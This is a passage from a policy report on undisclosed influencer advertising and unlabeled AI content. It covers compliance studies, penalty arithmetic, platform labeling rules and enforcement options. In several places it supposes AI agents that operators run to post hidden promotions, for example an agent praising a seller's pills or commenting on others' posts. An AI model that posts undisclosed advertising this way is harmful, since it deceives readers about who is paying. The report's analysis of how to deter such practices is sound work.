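Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, estimated that 96% of sponsored Twitter posts about 268 brands were not disclosed as advertisements. They examined more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of the brands, of which 773,393 carried a disclosure such as "#ad". To estimate how many of the others were also advertisements, they trained a program to distinguish the language of disclosed advertisements, such as "use code", from that of ordinary posts, such as "laugh out loud". The program flagged 24% of the posts it classified.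 After correcting for its errors in tests, they estimated that about 19 million posts were hidden advertisements.

Nobody knows which of those posts a company paid for, so the estimate assumes that hidden advertisements read like disclosed ones. The undisclosed share was still 82% in a version designed to undercount hidden advertisements. In tests, the program wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary posts, but even if the true rate were 20%, about 88% of sponsored posts would still be undisclosed. A harder problem is that an unpaid fan who passes on a discount code may write exactly like a paid influencer.

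*Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) used affiliate links to identify paid promotion among two million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024. These links earn a video's creator a commission when a viewer buys something. Of nearly 140,000 English-language videos with such links, 12% had a written disclosure that clearly met the FTC's standard. Another 19% had an ambiguous disclosure, such as one that didn't specify which links earned money. The remaining 69% had no disclosure or didn't explain that the creator received a commission. The researchers didn't check what creators said aloud, so they may have missed some adequate disclosures.

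In 2024 the European Commission and national consumer authorities checked the posts of 576 influencers. Nearly all of them posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it, according to ICPEN's copy of the official announcement, *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*. The 20% is a share of influencers, not posts, so an influencer who labeled nine out of ten advertisements could still be counted as not disclosing systematically.

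One British figure is much higher. Staff at the ASA, the advertising regulator, identified 769 likely advertisements by a random sample of influencers and judged that 57% were adequately disclosed (*Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*, 2025). But they relied on signs such as a discount code, an affiliate link or a label, so they may have missed advertisements without them, which would make compliance look better than it was. For example, a post by an invented customer who says only that a product worked would be easy to miss.

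The ASA then looked at travel, where disclosure had been poor. In the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026), only 20% of 276 advertisements were adequately disclosed, and 69% had no disclosure at all.

In a sting before the 2026 US midterm elections, 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates without disclosing that they were paid, according to NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026).

These estimates vary widely, mainly because the researchers used different methods to find hidden advertisements. But in every sample, a large share of people ignored a rule that they could usually have obeyed by adding one word.

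### Labels on AI content

Rules on disclosing AI content are newer and less consistent. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reviewed 40 platforms and found that 14 had rules about disclosing AI involvement when users post. Several platforms require a label only if the content looks realistic. The publishing site Medium has a stricter rule, which matters for agents because it covers AI-generated text. The rule exempts AI help with tasks such as grammar and outlining.

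*Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an AI Forensics study of largely automated TikTok accounts, also compared how consistently individual creators labeled their AI content. Only 10% always did, and 29.6% never did. The rest labeled some posts but not others, so most creators evidently knew how to disclose AI use but often didn't.

Earlier audits reviewed in *Drowning in AI Slop* found labels on at most about half of AI-generated posts, and creators had added most of those labels. By the summer of 2026, platforms were adding a larger share of the labels.

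Advertisers may disclose AI use even less often. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study of 509 brands by the detection company Resemble AI. The company flagged about one in 11 of the brands' Facebook and Instagram ad files as containing AI media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. Resemble has a commercial interest in the subject, and if its detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ads, about half of the flags were mistakes. Even then, only two of the roughly 1,700 correctly flagged files would have disclosed AI use. However, the law didn't necessarily require a label on all of these ads.

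### Four ways to raise compliance

| Approach | Main cost | Speed | Evidence needed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators sue operators | Investigators and lawyers for each case | Often years | Who the operator is, and proof of deception | Small improvements, with uncertain causes |
| Platforms limit reach or remove accounts | Detection, reviews, and harm to people whom the platform wrongly flags | Potentially minutes | A detector's flag or account records | Some for removing fake accounts; none published for demoting unlabeled AI posts |
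| Laws make platforms act | Supervision by regulators, compliance work by platforms | Years for a first case, then potentially fast | How a platform's systems perform overall | More labels in recent audits, with uncertain causes |
| AI companies and regulators act against suppliers | Monitoring of customers, or lawsuits against sellers | Days for a ban, years for a lawsuit | Customer logs or test purchases | Little; sellers of fake engagement still deliver |

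### Suing operators

Lawsuits are slow and reach few people. TruHeight's contractor began running bots in May 2023, and the FTC filed its complaint almost three years later. According to Ershov and colleagues, by early 2025 the FTC had not fined any influencer and had fined only one brand for hiding influencer advertising. That brand, the tea and skincare company Teami, paid $1 million. Divided among the 19 million hidden advertisements in the Twitter study, the fine would be about five cents each.

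Stricter rules seem to have helped a little. The average brand in the Twitter study hid 98.4% of its sponsored posts in 2014 and 94.4% in 2021. In December 2019, the FTC said disclosures should appear at the beginning of a post, but only nine of the 268 brands made a clear change. These nine tended to be older companies, such as Disney and Best Buy, and they also began to disclose more of their advertising.

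On YouTube, the share of affiliate videos that clearly complied rose from 5.5% before 2018 to 14.5% afterwards. Channels with more than a million subscribers did worst, although they should be the easiest for a regulator to watch. Neither study had a comparison group outside the FTC's reach, so it is unclear how much the FTC contributed.

Monitoring particular people may work better. The ASA found that 122 British Instagram accounts adequately disclosed 35% of their advertisements in 2021 and 49% in 2024, and it attributes part of the increase to its monitoring and enforcement. But it had changed its methods, and the accounts were publishing far fewer Stories (temporary posts). In 2024 they still disclosed less than the random sample did.

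The European sweep flagged 358 influencers for further attention, according to De La Feld (2024). The authorities don't appear to have published an overall count of how many they punished or how many changed their behavior.

### The deterrence sum

In the simplest model of deterrence, a seller obeys the law if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty is greater than what she gains by breaking it:

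chance of punishment needed to deter = gain ÷ penalty

The maximum FTC penalty was still $53,088 per violation in July 2026, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of federal regulations. Agencies normally raise their penalties every year, but 2026 had no cost-of-living adjustment, as a shipping regulator explained in the Federal Register (2026).

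If a fake post earns $5 and the maximum penalty is $53,088, the seller breaks even when the chance of punishment is about 1 in 10,600. Suppose that a fake post has a 10% chance of attracting an investigator's attention, and that the investigator has a 10% chance of identifying the operator. Suppose also that half of the identified operators are within reach of American courts, and that the FTC pursues one in 50 of those. The overall chance of punishment is then 1 in 10,000, so even with the maximum penalty, the seller would lose an average of only $5.31 for every $5 she gained.

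These percentages are illustrative, and some may be too optimistic. Investigators never identified the sender of 90,835 fake responses to the British vaping consultation, and the FTC has brought very few cases involving fake reviews. An operator abroad who sells through a shell company may face almost no risk.

Actual penalties are also lower than the maximum, which is only what the FTC can seek in litigation, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). If the typical penalty were $5,000 per post, the break-even chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. Devumi and its owner paid about 2% of the business's revenue from fake followers and views. A business with low costs would still profit after a penalty like that, even if punishment were certain.

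Scale creates another problem. A seller's gains grow with every post, but a court can't collect more than she has, which is why TruHeight paid less than a fifth of its judgment. Suppose the supplement seller has $100,000 that a court could seize, has already spent the campaign's earnings, and has each account post 100 times:

| Campaign | Gain at $5 per post | Most she can lose | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
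|---|---|---|---|
| One post | $5 | $53,088 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 40 accounts | $20,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 accounts | $500,000 | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |

A penalty per post strongly deters a company with money and a reputation from publishing a few fake posts, but only weakly deters the operator of a large network who has little to lose. This may partly explain why established brands responded to the FTC's 2019 guidance while most others didn't.

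The calculation also assumes that sellers know the law and weigh the likely fine before breaking it. About a fifth of the advertisements that the ASA counted as undisclosed carried a label, such as "gifted", that it considers inadequate. Clearer instructions might improve those influencers' compliance more than a larger fine would.

### Limiting reach and removing accounts

Platforms can act without knowing an operator's legal name or suing anyone. If a platform stops recommending a post, the operator also earns less from it than the $5 they hoped for.

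On 31 August 2026, Meta's Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts lacked a clear label, but not other AI content (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). It also renamed the label from "AI creator" to "AI-generated profile" (MediaPost, 2026, *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*).

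On 2 December, Instagram and Facebook extended the penalties to individual posts. They will no longer recommend realistic AI-generated images, video or audio that the creator hasn't labeled, and they can restrict everything posted by accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Facebook will also limit the reach of Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person without an "AI-generated Page" label, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026).

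There are no measured results yet. The rules for individual posts were days old in early December, and Meta doesn't appear to have published how many profiles it demoted under the August rule, or how many of their owners then added a label. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, calls effective enforcement an open question. Instagram acknowledges that automated detection misses some AI-generated posts.

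The rules would apply to the night-shift nurse if the seller gave her an AI-generated face. But they don't cover written posts, and losing recommendations has little effect on an agent that reaches readers by commenting on other people's posts.

The evidence on removing fake accounts is better. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research center, bought fake engagement on seven platforms, so it knew for certain which accounts were fake. More than 30,000 of them delivered over 100,000 likes, comments and other interactions. On average, the platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts, the highest rate since the tests began. X and the Russian network VKontakte removed the largest shares, while Instagram and TikTok each removed only a small share.

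Removal doesn't deter an operator who can replace the account cheaply. If a new account costs $20 and each post earns $5, the operator recovers the cost after four posts. Stanusch and colleagues saw TikTok creators return under new accounts with similar content after their old accounts had become inaccessible or they had changed their usernames.

Making disclosure automatic seems to work much better than leaving it to creators. When a creator tags a product through YouTube's shopping program, YouTube adds the words "Earns commission". Sun and colleagues found that clear compliance was about 45 percentage points higher for videos from the program than for comparable videos without the tool. Some of this difference exists because the researchers counted YouTube's notice as compliant. Creators also chose whether to join the program. But more than half of the affiliate videos from the program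 used only YouTube's tagged links, so many creators were willing to disclose when it took no effort.

YouTube can add this notice because it runs the program and knows who earns a commission. A platform has no such record when a seller has her own agent praise her pills.

### What happens to honest users

Automated penalties will also affect people who follow the rules. Suppose Facebook wrongly decides that a photographer's real picture came from an AI tool. It will notify her, and she can request a review or restore the picture's eligibility by labeling it as AI-generated. If reviews are slow, the false label may be her quickest option. The rule would then reduce the number of unlabeled posts but make the labels less accurate.

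Instagram exempts minor AI edits and obviously stylized content, such as cartoons, from its labeling rule, and warns creators before they post if a file shows signs of AI use, according to Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. The company also says that adding a label won't in itself make a post less visible. But *Drowning in AI Slop* cites two 2026 studies that found people can engage less with posts labeled as AI. If the recommendation system favors posts that people like and share, creators who label their posts could lose reach anyway.

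X is testing labels that its software applies automatically. In November 2026, the company's head of brand safety showed examples of labels that explain why the system flagged a post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, says that an explanation gives the person who posted it something specific to dispute and that X can use the corrections to train the system, but also warns about false positives. The experiment has no published results.

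In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that demotes a user's post to give reasons and, unless it is a small company, to offer a free complaints procedure in which software can't make the decision alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Outside the EU, users mostly depend on whatever review the platform provides.

Neither Meta nor X appears to have published how often its AI labels are wrong or how many appeals succeed. Those numbers matter because when agents are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag more people than agents.

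### Legal duties on platforms

Regulators can supervise a small number of platforms more easily than millions of accounts. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The DSA doesn't strictly require labels on deceptive AI content, but the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms label it and keep the labels when users reshare it.

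*Drowning in AI Slop* points out that platforms must also enforce their own terms. Meta requires creators to use labels, so the Commission can accuse the company of failing to enforce that rule.

There is little evidence of enforcement so far. The Commission fined X over misleading verification badges and other violations, but it doesn't appear to have fined any platform for failing to label AI content. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. A 2026 study by Sekwenz, cited in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that decisions about "synthetic media" mostly restricted the content's visibility rather than labeling it.

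Poor labeling can make enforcement harder too. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes a check of about 50 TikTok videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers wrote "ad" in the description without switching on TikTok's disclosure setting, so their videos lacked the platform's label and were missing from its searchable library of commercial content, where a regulator might look for them. Others chose the wrong label, and TikTok didn't seem to correct it. The sample is too small to give a reliable compliance rate.

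Instagram labeled one in seven AI test files in March 2026 and most of them in September. The AI Act's transparency rules took effect between those months, making this the strongest sign that legal pressure might raise compliance. After the March audit, David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. But nobody has shown that the law caused Instagram's improvement, and the company may have finished work it had already planned.

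China relies more on direct orders and campaigns. In June 2025, before the labeling measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. These totals covered many kinds of misuse. They show that the regulator can act on a large scale, but they don't measure what share of AI posts people labeled before or after the campaign. To measure that, outside researchers would need to repeat the same test uploads or searches over time, as they have for Western platforms.

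### Pressure on suppliers

A company that provides an AI model can ban an operator as soon as it discovers the operator's campaign. A ban costs far less than a lawsuit, and the company often has the best evidence because it can see the operator's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described campaigns they found on their own services, but neither appears to have published how many banned operators return under another name or move to a competitor. A ban has no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model.

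Lawsuits against sellers of fake engagement haven't ended the trade. Devumi closed in 2018, yet NATO StratCom COE easily found other companies to buy from. Closing one seller may remove many fake accounts at once, but its customers can switch to another seller.

Companies that pay commissions could have more influence, since they know whom they pay. Sun and colleagues found that only half of 30 major affiliate networks gave their members public guidance on disclosure. Videos with links to the networks that did were 11 percentage points more likely to carry a clear, compliant disclosure. This estimate adjusts for channel size and topic, but networks that publish guidance may also be stricter in other ways, such as withholding payments.

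The affiliate market is also concentrated. Amazon's program appeared in more than half of the YouTube videos with affiliate links. If Amazon refused to pay commissions on undisclosed links, an agent that relied on those commissions would lose its income even if nobody knew who ran it. The supplement seller wouldn't be affected because she sells her own pills, but she still needs a company to process card payments.
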